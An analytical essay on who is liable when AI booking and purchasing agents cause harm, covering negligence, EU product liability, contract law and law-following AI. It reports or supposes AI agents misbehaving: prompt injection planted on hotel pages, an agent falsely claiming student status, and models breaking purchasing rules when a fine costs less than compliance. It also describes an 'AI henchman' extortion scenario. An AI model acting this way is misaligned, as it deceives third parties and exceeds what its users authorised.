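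According to Axios' December report *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is meant to control. The worry is reasonable. A company with billions in revenue can cope with resident evaluators and a three-month wait more easily than a new rival can, and its engineers would probably help to write the tests. Gardhouse and colleagues have a similar concern about European standards. But the companies have even more influence now, since they select their own assessors. Sacks's objection is therefore a better argument for keeping the companies from writing the tests than against compulsory testing.

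Amodei's proposals concern the most powerful models, so they would affect a booking agent only through the model it uses. They would not reveal whether the agent's provider had built in a spending limit.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah shows how a government can impose design limits, testing and human review on a single system. Since 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's AI has issued new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The company calls this a first for the United States. Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, but Nolla's system makes the initial prescribing decision instead of repeating a doctor's.

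The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which patients apply to the skin. This restriction applies the principle of least privilege to medicine. Isotretinoin, a strong acne drug taken as a pill, can cause severe birth defects. A system limited to creams and gels cannot prescribe it, regardless of what the patient types or what errors the model makes. The list does not prevent the system from choosing the wrong cream or treating spots that are not acne.

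Human review covers some of those mistakes, and it loosens in stages.

| Patients | What the physician does | Effect on a wrong prescription |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Can stop it before the patient receives it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Can correct it, perhaps after treatment has begun |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Can correct it only if it is in the sample |

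If the system chose wrongly for one patient in 200, there would be a 61 percent chance of no errors among the first 100 patients and an 8 percent chance of none among the first 500. Weekly samples are therefore needed to find the rarer errors and to notice if the system gets worse. If the system treated 400 patients a week and made two mistakes, a weekly sample of 20 decisions would include a mistake about one week in ten.

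The number of patients should not be the only condition for loosening review. A state that copied the scheme would also want to set in advance how many physician corrections would halt the move to the next stage, and to restart the count when the company changes the model.

In the EU, such a system would probably be a medical device that needs a notified body's approval, which would make it a high-risk AI system from August 2028. Its provider would have to meet general requirements before the first sale. Utah instead wrote specific conditions for one product and is collecting much of the evidence while patients use it. Utah's approach is faster and easier to adjust, but it exposes the first patients to more uncertainty, and officials could hardly negotiate separate terms for every agent on the market.

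The scheme also suits prescriptions better than it would suit travel. A physician can check a prescription against the patient's symptoms and accepted medical practice. A state could limit a booking agent to refundable fares and require someone to approve its first 100 trips, but an outside reviewer looking at a ticket to Lisbon could not tell which month the traveller meant.

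## How courts judge an agent's design after harm

Design and testing rules apply mainly before an agent harms anyone. If it causes a loss anyway, the injured person may sue, and a court must decide whether the design makes anyone liable. Heckman and Wobbrock wrote their 1999 article to tell designers how such a case might go under American law, which differs between states but rests on shared principles.

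### What a careful designer would have done

Negligence is carelessness that causes a foreseeable kind of harm. According to Heckman and Wobbrock, an injured person must show that the designer failed to use reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the law makes the designer responsible for that kind of harm. The designer may still have a defence, such as the user's own carelessness.

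Reasonable care is what a prudent person would have done in the same situation, so good intentions do not help. Other designers' practices are some evidence of reasonable care, but in a fast-moving field a common practice may no longer be reasonable. Courts often weigh the probability and size of an injury against the burden of preventing it. Under this test, a precaution is required if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the reduction in the probability of harm and L is the loss.

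Suppose the booking agent buys a ticket for the wrong month once in 1,000 trips, and each mistake costs the user 580 euros. Comparing the ticket with the date on the organisers' website would catch half of these mistakes, saving users an average of 0.0005 × 580 euros, or 29 cents, a trip. Leaving out the check looks careless if it would cost the provider two cents, but seems reasonable if it would cost a euro because an employee has to do it.

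The missing check must also have caused the loss. If the airline cancelled the flight, a date check would have made no difference. Finally, the designer must have been able to foresee the kind of injury, though not its extent. Heckman and Wobbrock imagined an error that makes a sleeping laptop beep loudly. The designer should foresee that someone carrying the laptop might drop it, but need not foresee that the noise would start an avalanche.

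When the user was careless too, most states divide the blame. If a court finds the designer 10 percent at fault and the user 90 percent, the user recovers a tenth of the loss in some states and nothing in others. A provider could use a log showing that the user approved the agent's action to argue that the user was mostly at fault.

### Two tests of a defective design

Under strict products liability, a maker can owe compensation without having been careless. Consumers would struggle to prove negligence, whereas producers can insure against losses and are better placed to prevent them. The injured person must still show that the product was defective. Heckman and Wobbrock found two tests for a defective design:

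- In most states, a design was defective if its maker could have removed the risk without seriously reducing the product's usefulness.
- In some states, it was defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

A few states accepted either test. The choice of test could decide a case about prompt injection. A claimant might argue that the provider should have separated planning from reading, as CaMeL does. The provider would reply that agents complete far fewer tasks that way. That reply is strong under the risk-utility test but weaker under the consumer-expectations test, because most people probably do not expect text on a hotel's web page to be able to control their agent. If the agent lacked a spending limit, the risk-utility test favours the claimant, since a limit is easy to add and takes little away from the product.

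Lerch (2023), in *All Agents Created Equal*, a study of European and German law, distinguishes software errors from legal defects. Engineers call a program correct if it does what its specification requires, but a correct program can still be legally defective because the specification left out a safety feature. An error that has nothing to do with safety is not a defect. For some problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, no practical method always gives the best answer, so the public cannot expect perfection. The maker must still test to a reasonable extent, and some products may be too dangerous to sell.

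Lerch suggests that behaviour written as explicit rules may therefore face a stricter standard than behaviour a system has learned. If the booking agent's scaffold has a spending limit of 600 euros but lets 800 through, a court can easily see that it failed. A model's choice between two dates is harder to judge. This difference could reward a provider for leaving the spending limit to the model, but the claimant could answer that a limit in the scaffold was a feasible safer design.

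### Unpredictability as an excuse

Heckman and Wobbrock thought an agent's ability to learn might be enough to excuse its designer from negligence, because nobody can reasonably foresee every adaptation to every user. But they also expected autonomy to lead to more claims against designers, since users would be harder to blame.

Whether a provider can excuse a harm as unforeseeable depends on how specifically a court describes that harm. The provider could not have foreseen that an email about a follow-up workshop would lead to a ticket for 11 April, but anyone could foresee that an agent that takes dates from emails will sometimes buy a ticket for the wrong day. Since the designer has to foresee only the nature of the injury, the broader description seems right. The excuse is more convincing for a new kind of harm, and becomes less so with each published example.

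They also claimed that thoughtful design can remove "much, perhaps most" of the potential liability. Good design prevents some accidents and gives the designer evidence of reasonable care when others happen. They expected courts to hold designers responsible where users could not understand what an agent could do or how it would decide, so a clear interface is also part of the defence. But they gave examples of design measures without counting cases, and said that a definitive study was beyond the scope of their article. The claim is most plausible for negligence, because the court examines how careful the designer was. Under strict liability, a careful designer is still liable if the product is defective.

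### Blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". The rule began as bill AB 316, which the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes as a simple guardrail that will remain effective as the technology changes.

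The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants cannot deny responsibility just because the agent caused the harm, but they may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on such defences, according to a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025). If a provider argues that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that raises questions about what it tested and what it knew, and therefore about the agent's design.

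The rule also applies to people who use an agent. If someone's booking agent reserves every room in a small hotel by mistake and the hotel sues, the user cannot use the defense that the agent acted alone. The user could still argue that the provider was partly at fault.

A tribunal in British Columbia reached a similar result without such a statute in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a bereavement fare after the trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay compensation. The chatbot only answered questions, so the tribunal did not address what happens when software makes a purchase.

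Regulators have rejected the excuse too. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the cause was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority replied that whoever deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it. French, British, Italian and Greek regulators took the same view of Clearview AI, whose software had collected more than three billion images of faces. These cases involved scoring and data collection under laws that require a particular outcome, so they are weaker evidence of how a court would treat an agent's purchase under a law that requires only reasonable care.

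### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December as the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An agent already on sale in Europe comes under the new rules if its maker substantially modifies it.

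The directive settles a doubt that Heckman and Wobbrock raised. In 1999, strict liability in the United States covered tangible products but not services, so an agent that delivered a service might not have been covered. Under the directive, software is a product, whether it runs on a phone or on the maker's servers. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

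Under European Union law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging defectiveness, courts must consider the product's ability to learn after sale. According to the preamble, a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This is close to the opposite of the excuse that Heckman and Wobbrock thought might succeed. A maker also cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger in a warning.

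The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be very hard with a language model. A court must therefore presume that the product was defective in any of these situations, unless the maker proves otherwise:

- The maker fails to disclose evidence that it has to hand over.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A missing log counts if the law required one.
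- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Proof would be excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

A claimant does not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to benefit from the last presumption.

Makers are not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available at the relevant time. This defence would hardly help with prompt injection, which is a well-known weakness. Makers are also normally not liable for a defect that arises after sale, unless it comes from software or updates within their control. The provider of an online agent controls both, so it remains responsible for a fault that a new model introduces.

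A court can reduce the compensation if the user was at fault, but not because a third party contributed to the harm. If an attacker plants text that exploits a defect in an agent, and the agent destroys a user's files, the attacker's role does not reduce the maker's liability.

For the booking agent, however, the most important provision is the list of damage covered: death, injury, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data that people do not use professionally. The maker of an agent that erases a user's family photographs may therefore owe compensation, unless the user can restore them free of charge from a backup. The directive does not cover a loss of money alone, such as 580 euros spent by an agent on a useless ticket, nor does it cover a breach of privacy or discrimination. Heckman and Wobbrock reported a similar gap in most American states, where strict liability did not cover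 purely economic losses.

### Knowledge, control and monitoring

Even where autonomy is no excuse, it may be unfair or pointless to blame a company that could not have prevented the harm. Reed and colleagues draw on the argument that someone is responsible only if they know of a risk and can control it at the same time. The company that trains a model knows some of its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the company that adapts the model knows more about its use and less about its weaknesses. A bank that then uses the agent knows its own business best. Regulation places most of the burden on the bank, even though it may never learn what the other two companies discovered, often because they treat it as confidential.

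The directive deals with part of this problem by letting an injured person claim from both the maker of a product and the maker of a defective component. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other. This spreads the cost after an accident, but doesn't by itself give the bank the information it needed beforehand.

Reed and colleagues point out that a firm that monitors its agent closely produces evidence against itself, while one that hardly monitors it can plausibly plead ignorance. The evidence may establish responsibility even if it comes too late to prevent the harm. One finding can also cause trouble under several laws. If a financial regulator makes a bank check for bias and the bank finds it, the same record may show breaches of data protection law and the AI Act.

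The directive weakens makers' incentive to avoid learning about defects in their own products. A maker can argue that a defect was undiscoverable, but the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so its own ignorance doesn't help. The absence of a log that the law required also counts against the maker. But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, and a firm worried about a fine or a negligence claim over lost money may still prefer not to look for problems. A legislature could reduce that incentive by treating poor monitoring as a breach in itself.

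Courts also need a standard for reasonable care by a machine. Reed and colleagues propose that an AI should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation, which lets courts rely on evidence from human experts. British law already requires the safety principles for self-driving vehicles to aim for at least the level of a careful and competent human driver. A booking agent would be compared with a human travel agent, which works well for mistakes either might make, such as booking the wrong date. The comparison is harder if the booking agent makes fewer mistakes overall but occasionally does something absurd, such as buying forty tickets for one traveller, because the result depends on whether the court considers its overall record or the individual act.

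### Whether meeting a standard should excuse the maker

One reason to excuse a provider that followed an official design standard is that courts judge the design in hindsight. Suppose a standard lets agents buy anything under 100 euros without asking, because people stop reading prompts when they see too many. A court that hears about one mistaken purchase of 90 euros may think that one more prompt would have been no trouble, but the people who wrote the standard had to consider all the other prompts as well. Excusing providers that comply would also give companies a strong reason to adopt the standard and let them predict their costs.

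Reed and colleagues note that when a firm has followed a regulator's guidance, the regulator often limits the firm's responsibility to fixing the failure. This makes an apparently absolute duty closer to a duty of diligence.

However, a standard can only deal with dangers its drafters knew about, and new attacks on agents appear faster than committees can revise standards. If compliance were a complete defence, a maker would have less reason to fix a weakness that the standard had missed. Companies that help to draft a standard would also be helping to set the terms of their own immunity, while the injured person, who had no say in the standard, would bear the loss. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators know enough about agents to prescribe how to manage their risks, and warn that detailed processes can turn into box-ticking.

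Under the directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule, but a maker who obeys every rule can still be liable. Compliance excuses the maker only if it caused the defect, for instance if a statute required the feature that did the damage. Following a voluntary standard would probably not excuse the maker, because the maker could have chosen another design.

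A limited excuse seems better than either extreme. A court could presume that a feature was adequate if it met a recent and specific standard, and let the claimant rebut this by showing that the maker knew, or should have known, of a danger the standard did not address. This would suit a spending limit, which an inspector can check against a precise rule, much better than a general requirement of "appropriate" oversight. Meeting that requirement is weak evidence that users catch mistakes.

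### Who is bound by an agent's purchase

Product liability does not cover purely financial losses, so responsibility for an agent's mistaken purchase may depend on contract law. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute. The Act treats an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, so a contract can bind that person even if nobody looked at what the agent did.

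The act also rewards sellers whose agents let people prevent or correct errors. Under Arizona's version, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent may undo the transaction if the agent gave no opportunity to do so. The individual must promptly report the error, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it.

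If a traveller types "April" instead of "March" on an airline's automated sales page and the page charges the card at once, the traveller may be able to cancel under this rule. The airline can protect its sale by first showing a page with the full details and asking for confirmation. The rule then no longer applies, because the traveller has had a chance to correct the error.

However, the rule was written to protect people from a seller's machine, and it covers only errors made by individuals. If the traveller asks for March and their own booking agent chooses April, the agent made the error, so the traveller has to rely on the general law of mistake or on the airline's terms.

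UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, addresses that situation in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries may adopt. As Reed and colleagues summarise it, the user of an automated system is responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew or ought to have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. An airline that sells one ordinary ticket for April has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the user is bound, but an airline that sells forty seats on one flight under the same passenger's name probably ought to realise that something is wrong. The hotel that hid an instruction to book the suite would have a particularly weak case, because it intended to make agents do what their users had not asked for.

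An agent's design could affect the result under this rule. If the booking agent sent the airline the user's limits with each order, such as "one traveller, arriving before 12 March", an order for an April ticket would contradict the limits sent with it, and the airline would have much more reason to notice the mistake. Sellers might refuse to accept such limits, but a standard format would let their systems check them automatically.

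### A well-designed agent and a ticket for April

Suppose a provider has built the booking agent with care. Its payment token is capped at 600 euros, it checks its dates against the organisers' website, and in realistic tests it bought a ticket for the wrong month once in 10,000 trips. One user has allowed it to buy without asking. The organisers' page lists the follow-up workshop's date under the conference's name, so the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for 11 April at 580 euros.

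The airline can probably keep the money, because it sold an ordinary ticket at an ordinary price. A negligence claim against the provider would probably fail, because the provider took sensible precautions and a further check might cost more than it saved. The EU directive does not cover the loss. California's rule bars a defense that this provider does not need. The user loses 580 euros unless the provider's terms or national contract law entitle them to a refund.

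Small changes to the facts could lead to a different result.

| Change | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| The provider knew the mistake was common and left out a two-cent check | The user has a much stronger negligence claim, if the court allows one for lost money |
| The order told the airline that the user had to arrive before 12 March | Under UNCITRAL's rule, the airline may be unable to hold the user to the purchase |
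| The agent also erased the user's private photographs | The EU directive covers the photographs, if a defect caused their loss, but still not the ticket |

The precautions that make such mistakes rare also make it harder for the remaining victims to recover their money. A provider could solve this by promising to refund tickets its agent buys for the wrong month. If the agent makes one such mistake in 10,000 trips and a ticket costs 580 euros, the promise would cost the provider about six cents a trip.

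## Whether design measures can replace legal rules

If booking agents never bought the wrong ticket, nobody would need a rule about who pays for one. Someone who wants design to replace law in this way has to accept five claims about the harm in question:

1. A design measure prevents the harm, whereas a law only deters people from causing it.
2. Designers can foresee the harm when they build the agent.
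3. They can write the rule against it as code.
4. Every maker will adopt the measure.
5. Nobody will need a remedy afterwards.

Overspending by an agent with a capped payment token is one of the few harms for which all five come close to being true. Anyone can foresee overspending, applying the rule means comparing two numbers, and the issuer enforces the cap no matter who made the agent.

### Prevention and deterrence

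Wobbrock's view that law can deter privacy violations but not prevent them came from Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who catalogued computer failures. Wobbrock also cited the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. It had found that American privacy law offered remedies only after a misuse and left people to protect their own interests, though many lacked the time or money to do so.

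Neumann's point is strongest for irreversible harms, such as the leak of a private email. The contrast between design measures and legal rules is weaker when the measures depend on the model, because these only make harm less likely, as the threat of a fine does.

Law can also act in advance. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out that American states grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes. Courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law, and can bar some offenders from running another. These rules limit which kinds of company may exist, much as design requirements limit which kinds of agent may be sold.

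### Harms that nobody listed

A designer can block only the harms that somebody has thought of. Suppose a user asks a booking agent for a flight under 600 euros. The cheapest ordinary fare is 640 euros, but the airline sells student tickets for 560. The agent falsely ticks a box saying the user is a student. The payment goes through because it is under the user's 600-euro cap. The airline loses 80 euros because of the false statement, and the user may have trouble at the gate.

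Reed and colleagues explain that the user of an autonomous software agent sets the goal but the agent chooses the means, so it may do things that nobody expected. Laws against deception can apply even if nobody predicted the particular deception, because they cover false statements in general. A court would still have to decide who is responsible for a statement that an agent made.

A provider can correct a design faster than a court can decide a case. Once it hears of the false declaration, it can make the scaffold ask the user to confirm any statement about their status, and every copy of the agent may have the fix within a day. But by then somebody has already borne the first loss, and a provider whose customers benefit from cheap tickets needs a reason to look for such cases.

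### Clear and fuzzy standards

Some harms are easy to foresee but hard to forbid in code. Heckman and Wobbrock borrowed a distinction from James Moor, between clear and fuzzy standards, that helps to explain why. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) gave betting on a horse as an example of a decision with a clear standard, because the horse either wins or loses. Choosing a career has a fuzzy standard, because at least some choices are hard to call correct or incorrect. A bettor's record shows how good they are, even if they cannot explain their choices. A professor's grades may have no such record, so one has to examine the reasons for them.

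The scaffold can enforce a rule only if the rule sets a clear standard and the scaffold has the relevant facts before the agent acts. It can enforce "Spend no more than 600 euros", but no programmer can write a check for "Act reasonably" because that standard is too fuzzy. "Bet only on the winning horse" is a clear standard, but the scaffold cannot enforce it because nobody can write a program that always picks the winner before the race.

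| Rule for the booking agent | Can people tell afterwards whether it kept the rule? | Can the scaffold enforce it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Spend no more than 600 euros | Yes | Yes |
| Buy a ticket for the right month | Yes | Only if it has the right dates |
| Act reasonably | Sometimes | No |

A designer can replace a vague rule with a precise one that roughly matches it. Instead of telling the agent to "choose a reasonable connection", the scaffold could reject any flight connection under 45 minutes. That would exclude a sensible 40-minute connection at a small airport and allow a 50-minute one at an airport where passport control takes an hour.

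The correct way to apply a legal rule may also change over time. Almada (2023), in *Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures*, gives the example of a law that requires social media platforms to remove hate speech automatically. A post's legality can depend on whether it was a joke or a protest, and on what a society finds acceptable at the time. Designers are unlikely to anticipate all of this, and a filter that was accurate when they built it may become outdated.

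Wobbrock used Moor's distinction as a limit, and wanted no agent to make significant decisions under fuzzy standards. Moor was more permissive. He described MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its advice. In an early trial, specialists found 75 percent of its recommendations acceptable. Moor thought people could let a computer make such decisions if its reasons were sound and the results were better than the alternative. He ruled out only decisions about people's basic goals and values.

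### Agents that follow the law

Language models weaken the objection that fuzzy rules do not fit into code, because they can work with rules written in ordinary language. O'Keefe and colleagues use this ability in their proposal for "law-following AI". Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code, whereas this proposal calls for agents that can find the laws that apply, reason about them, keep up with changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Such an agent would refuse an illegal instruction, just as a human agent has no duty to carry one out. One advantage is that an agent that recognised the false student declaration as deception could refuse to make it, even though no programmer had anticipated the case.

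Many offences require a state of mind, such as knowing that a statement is false, and scholars disagree about whether an AI can have one. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to handle this. One is to judge only the act, so an agent complies if it never makes a false statement to obtain someone's property. Another is to ask whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm.

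Proponents of designing agents to follow the law think the case for it is strongest where agents do the work of government officials, whom legal immunities often protect from being sued. They are unsure which other agents the requirement should cover, and they do not expect perfect obedience to every law. They also want legislation to make it compulsory. In high-stakes settings, for example, someone might have to demonstrate that an agent follows the law before receiving permission to use it. The proposal would leave legal rules in place, since agents need laws to follow and courts to settle what those laws mean.

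More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on law-following AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). Their interest does not establish whether agents would obey the law in practice.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as Penny, a purchasing assistant that staff consulted in a company chat. Penny's instructions were to keep costs down and deliver on time, and they included a state regulation about purchases over $1,000. An employee wanted toner cartridges, and Penny had to recommend one of five sellers. The two with the required environmental certificate charged $5,200 and $5,800, while the other three charged between $2,800 and $3,100 and delivered faster.

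When the instructions said that the regulation "requires" certified sellers and mentioned no penalty, 10 of the 12 models complied every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven models and did not change in the other five. It fell from 100 percent to 34 percent in Gemini 3 Flash, for example, and from 100 percent to 48 percent in Gemma 4 31B. The cheapest certified seller cost exactly $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, so breaking the rule saved more than the expected fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a well-known study of day-care centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because the parents saw the fine as a price.

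Across all the experiments, the models' average compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent. Those averages are harder to interpret because some versions of the instructions said the rule was not mandatory, and an agent that then picks a cheap seller has arguably done nothing wrong. Pressure from managers and employees also led to many violations. In 96 percent of more than 6,000 violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it was breaking, so the models seldom broke a rule because they were unaware of it.

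None of the 12 models tested was among the strongest of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. But the test was easy, because a seller either has the certificate or lacks it. Models that break a clear rule to save money seem unlikely to comply better with a vague one, which leaves more room to justify a violation.

Other tests had similar results. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tend to put the task ahead of American copyright law. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gave agents ordinary requests that they could fulfil illegally and found that current training methods do not make agents as reliable as the law demands, though it did not test tasks with several steps. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) suggests that this happens because agents earn rewards for finishing tasks whether or not they followed the rules. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) cites alignment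 research on models' behaviour as reason to doubt that developers can make legal compliance last at all.

A scaffold that blocked orders above $1,000 from uncertified sellers would have made all 12 models comply with the purchasing rule, whatever each model tried to do. It makes sense to enforce clear rules in the scaffold and to rely on the model's grasp of the law only for rules that nobody can put into code. A model that usually refuses to break those rules is better than one that never refuses, but it cannot replace a court.

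### Makers and users who do not want the safeguards

If a company copies a carefully designed booking agent, removes the spending check and the approval prompts, and advertises the result as faster, the original design does not protect that company's customers.

In the 1990s, the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) concludes that this prediction has not come true. People buy agents even though prompt injection remains unsolved. If the prediction had been right, the market would have punished companies that sold unsafe agents.

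Other businesses can supply some of the missing protection. A card issuer's cap applies to the stripped-down agent too, and an app store could refuse to sell it. But the issuer sees only payments, and the store may earn more by selling the agent. A legal requirement applies to the company whatever its customers or partners want.

Users with an unlawful aim are a harder case, because most measures that make agents safe are meant to keep them faithful to their users. Narrow permissions, logs and stop buttons help a criminal control an agent as well as they help anyone else. O'Keefe and colleagues describe an agent that does exactly what the gang using it wants. It finds a 16-year-old who has made $100,000 on a cryptocurrency, gathers his contacts from data brokers, fabricates compromising pictures of him, and threatens to send the pictures out unless he hands over 90 percent of the money.

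O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that breaks the law whenever doing so serves its user and the risk is worth taking. Like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit, it may obey many laws to avoid attention. It also has no reason to betray its user in return for a lighter sentence. They expect some ordinary people to want henchmen too, since they might not mind if an agent broke a few minor rules for them. Each refusal makes an agent less useful to the person paying for it, so makers have a reason not to build refusals in.

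A provider can train its model to refuse extortion, and that will stop some criminals. Others will download a model and run it with their own scaffold. The police can still pursue the gang, and the boy can still claim his money back if they find it.

### Liability compared with safety regulation

Lawmakers who want to make companies take precautions can hold them liable for harm or require the precaution in advance. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that decide which works better:

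- whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk;
- whether the company could pay in full for the harm it might do;
- whether it might never face a claim;
- what each system costs to run.

Suppose a small company sells an agent that manages other firms' files, and the agent could do 1 million euros of harm by destroying them. A precaution that costs 20,000 euros would cut the chance of this from 5 percent to 1 percent. The company has assets of 100,000 euros, so that is the most it can pay.

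| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 50,000 euros | 10,000 euros | 40,000 euros |
| Company's expected liability | 5,000 euros | 1,000 euros | 4,000 euros |

The precaution is worth twice what it costs, but the company would spend 20,000 euros to save itself only 4,000. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had assets of at least 500,000 euros. Liability alone therefore fails, and a rule that requires the precaution does better. If there were no liability either, the company would gain nothing from the precaution except the business of customers who noticed the difference. A maker that relies on design measures alone is in this position.

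A company that can pay damages may still avoid paying them. If only 40 percent of the victims brought a successful claim, even a very rich company would expect the precaution to save it just 16,000 euros in damages, and so would leave it out. This matters for consumer agents because few people will go to court over a 580-euro ticket.

Compulsory insurance could make liability effective in the example. An insurer that covered the full million would charge the company about 40,000 euros less for taking the precaution, provided that the insurer could check whether the company had taken it.

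Liability works better than regulation when the regulator knows too little. Suppose ten providers could each take a precaution costing 20,000 euros. All of them can pay for any harm they do, and their victims always sue. The precaution would avoid 40,000 euros of expected harm for each of the two providers whose agents handle medical records, but only 5,000 for each of the eight whose agents only look up train times. Each provider knows which kind it is, but the regulator cannot tell them apart and has to treat all ten alike.

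| | Cost of precautions | Expected harm avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator requires the precaution | 200,000 euros | 120,000 euros | Loss of 80,000 euros |
| Providers are liable for harm | 40,000 euros | 80,000 euros | Gain of 40,000 euros |

Under liability, the two risky providers take the precaution because it saves them money, and the other eight sensibly do not. Regulators of agents may often be in this position, since the risk depends on an agent's tools and accounts, and defences change from year to year.

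In the 1983 version of the paper, Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident between private parties, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation. The wrong ticket fits neither category well, because the loss is too small to sue over or to attract a regulator. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that using both is generally better than using one, because regulators lack information and companies do not expect to pay for all the harm they do. For agents, a regulator could require the few precautions it understands well, such as an enforceable spending limit, and liability could give providers a reason to deal with the rest.

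### People who agreed to nothing

No set of precautions prevents every harm, so somebody will eventually want compensation. If a provider promises to refund wrongly booked tickets, its own customers may not need to sue.

Such a promise does not help a bystander. Suppose the user's mailbox contains a message from a friend about an illness, and text planted on a hotel's page causes the agent to copy that message into the booking form. Reed and colleagues call someone in the friend's position a "recipient", a person who experiences an AI's action without having had any part in it. The friend accepted no terms, saw no approval prompt, and may not know that the agent exists. The provider's log could show what happened, but the friend has no right to see it unless a law grants one.

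As Moor put it, "One cannot sue a computer," so someone else has to answer for the harm. The friend cannot settle who is responsible by contract with people they have never dealt with. Privacy law can give the friend a claim against the user, the provider or the hotel, although each of them may blame the others.

Two agents can also cause harm together even if neither is faulty. Suppose a booking agent checks the price of a hotel room every ten minutes overnight, in case it falls. The hotel's own agent treats each visit as a sign of demand and raises the price by 1 percent. After eight hours and 48 visits, a room that cost 160 euros costs 258. A traveller who telephones in the morning pays 98 euros too much. Each agent did what its designer intended and would have passed any test run on it alone.

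When a booking agent's repeated visits cause a problem with a hotel's agent, either designer could prevent it. The booking agent could check less often, or the hotel's agent could ignore repeated visits from the same source. Since one change is enough, each company can wait for the other to make it. A legislature or regulator can resolve this by requiring one of them to act.

However, existing law may be no better prepared than the designers. The traveller would struggle to show that either company was careless. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may not cover actions that are harmless when a person takes them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. In one of its examples, large numbers of agents learn to get around the rules against manipulating financial markets. The law still has an advantage in such cases, because somebody has the authority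 to change it for everyone at once.

### Designers as rule-makers

Even a measure that works perfectly depends on someone's decision about what it should forbid. Almada examines "regulation by design", in which the law obliges designers to build a legal requirement into a system, which then enforces it on all users. Designers have to interpret the requirement before they can build it in, which makes them rule-makers.

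Suppose a statute forbids agents to spend more than their users have authorised. A user sets a limit of 600 euros for a trip that costs 596 euros, plus a city tax of 8 euros that the hotel collects on arrival. Someone must decide whether the tax counts towards the limit. Either answer is defensible, but the designer's answer will apply to every customer, most of whom will never learn that there was a choice. When companies write the technical standards, they make many such choices before a designer starts work.

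Almada separates two reasons people may have for accepting a rule: they like its results, or they had a say in it. Software can do well on results if code can express the requirement, because it treats everyone alike. It gives people little say, since designers do not face elections or hold public debates. Almada disputes some scholars' argument that software makes enforcement fairer by removing officials' arbitrary decisions, saying that software replaces them with designers' arbitrary decisions.

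The problem gets worse over time because a program keeps applying its designer's original interpretation of the law until someone rewrites it, whereas a court can reinterpret an old statute. Some businesses and public bodies still depend on systems from the 1970s that few people now know how to change. Future users may therefore be bound by interpretations that nobody would choose today.

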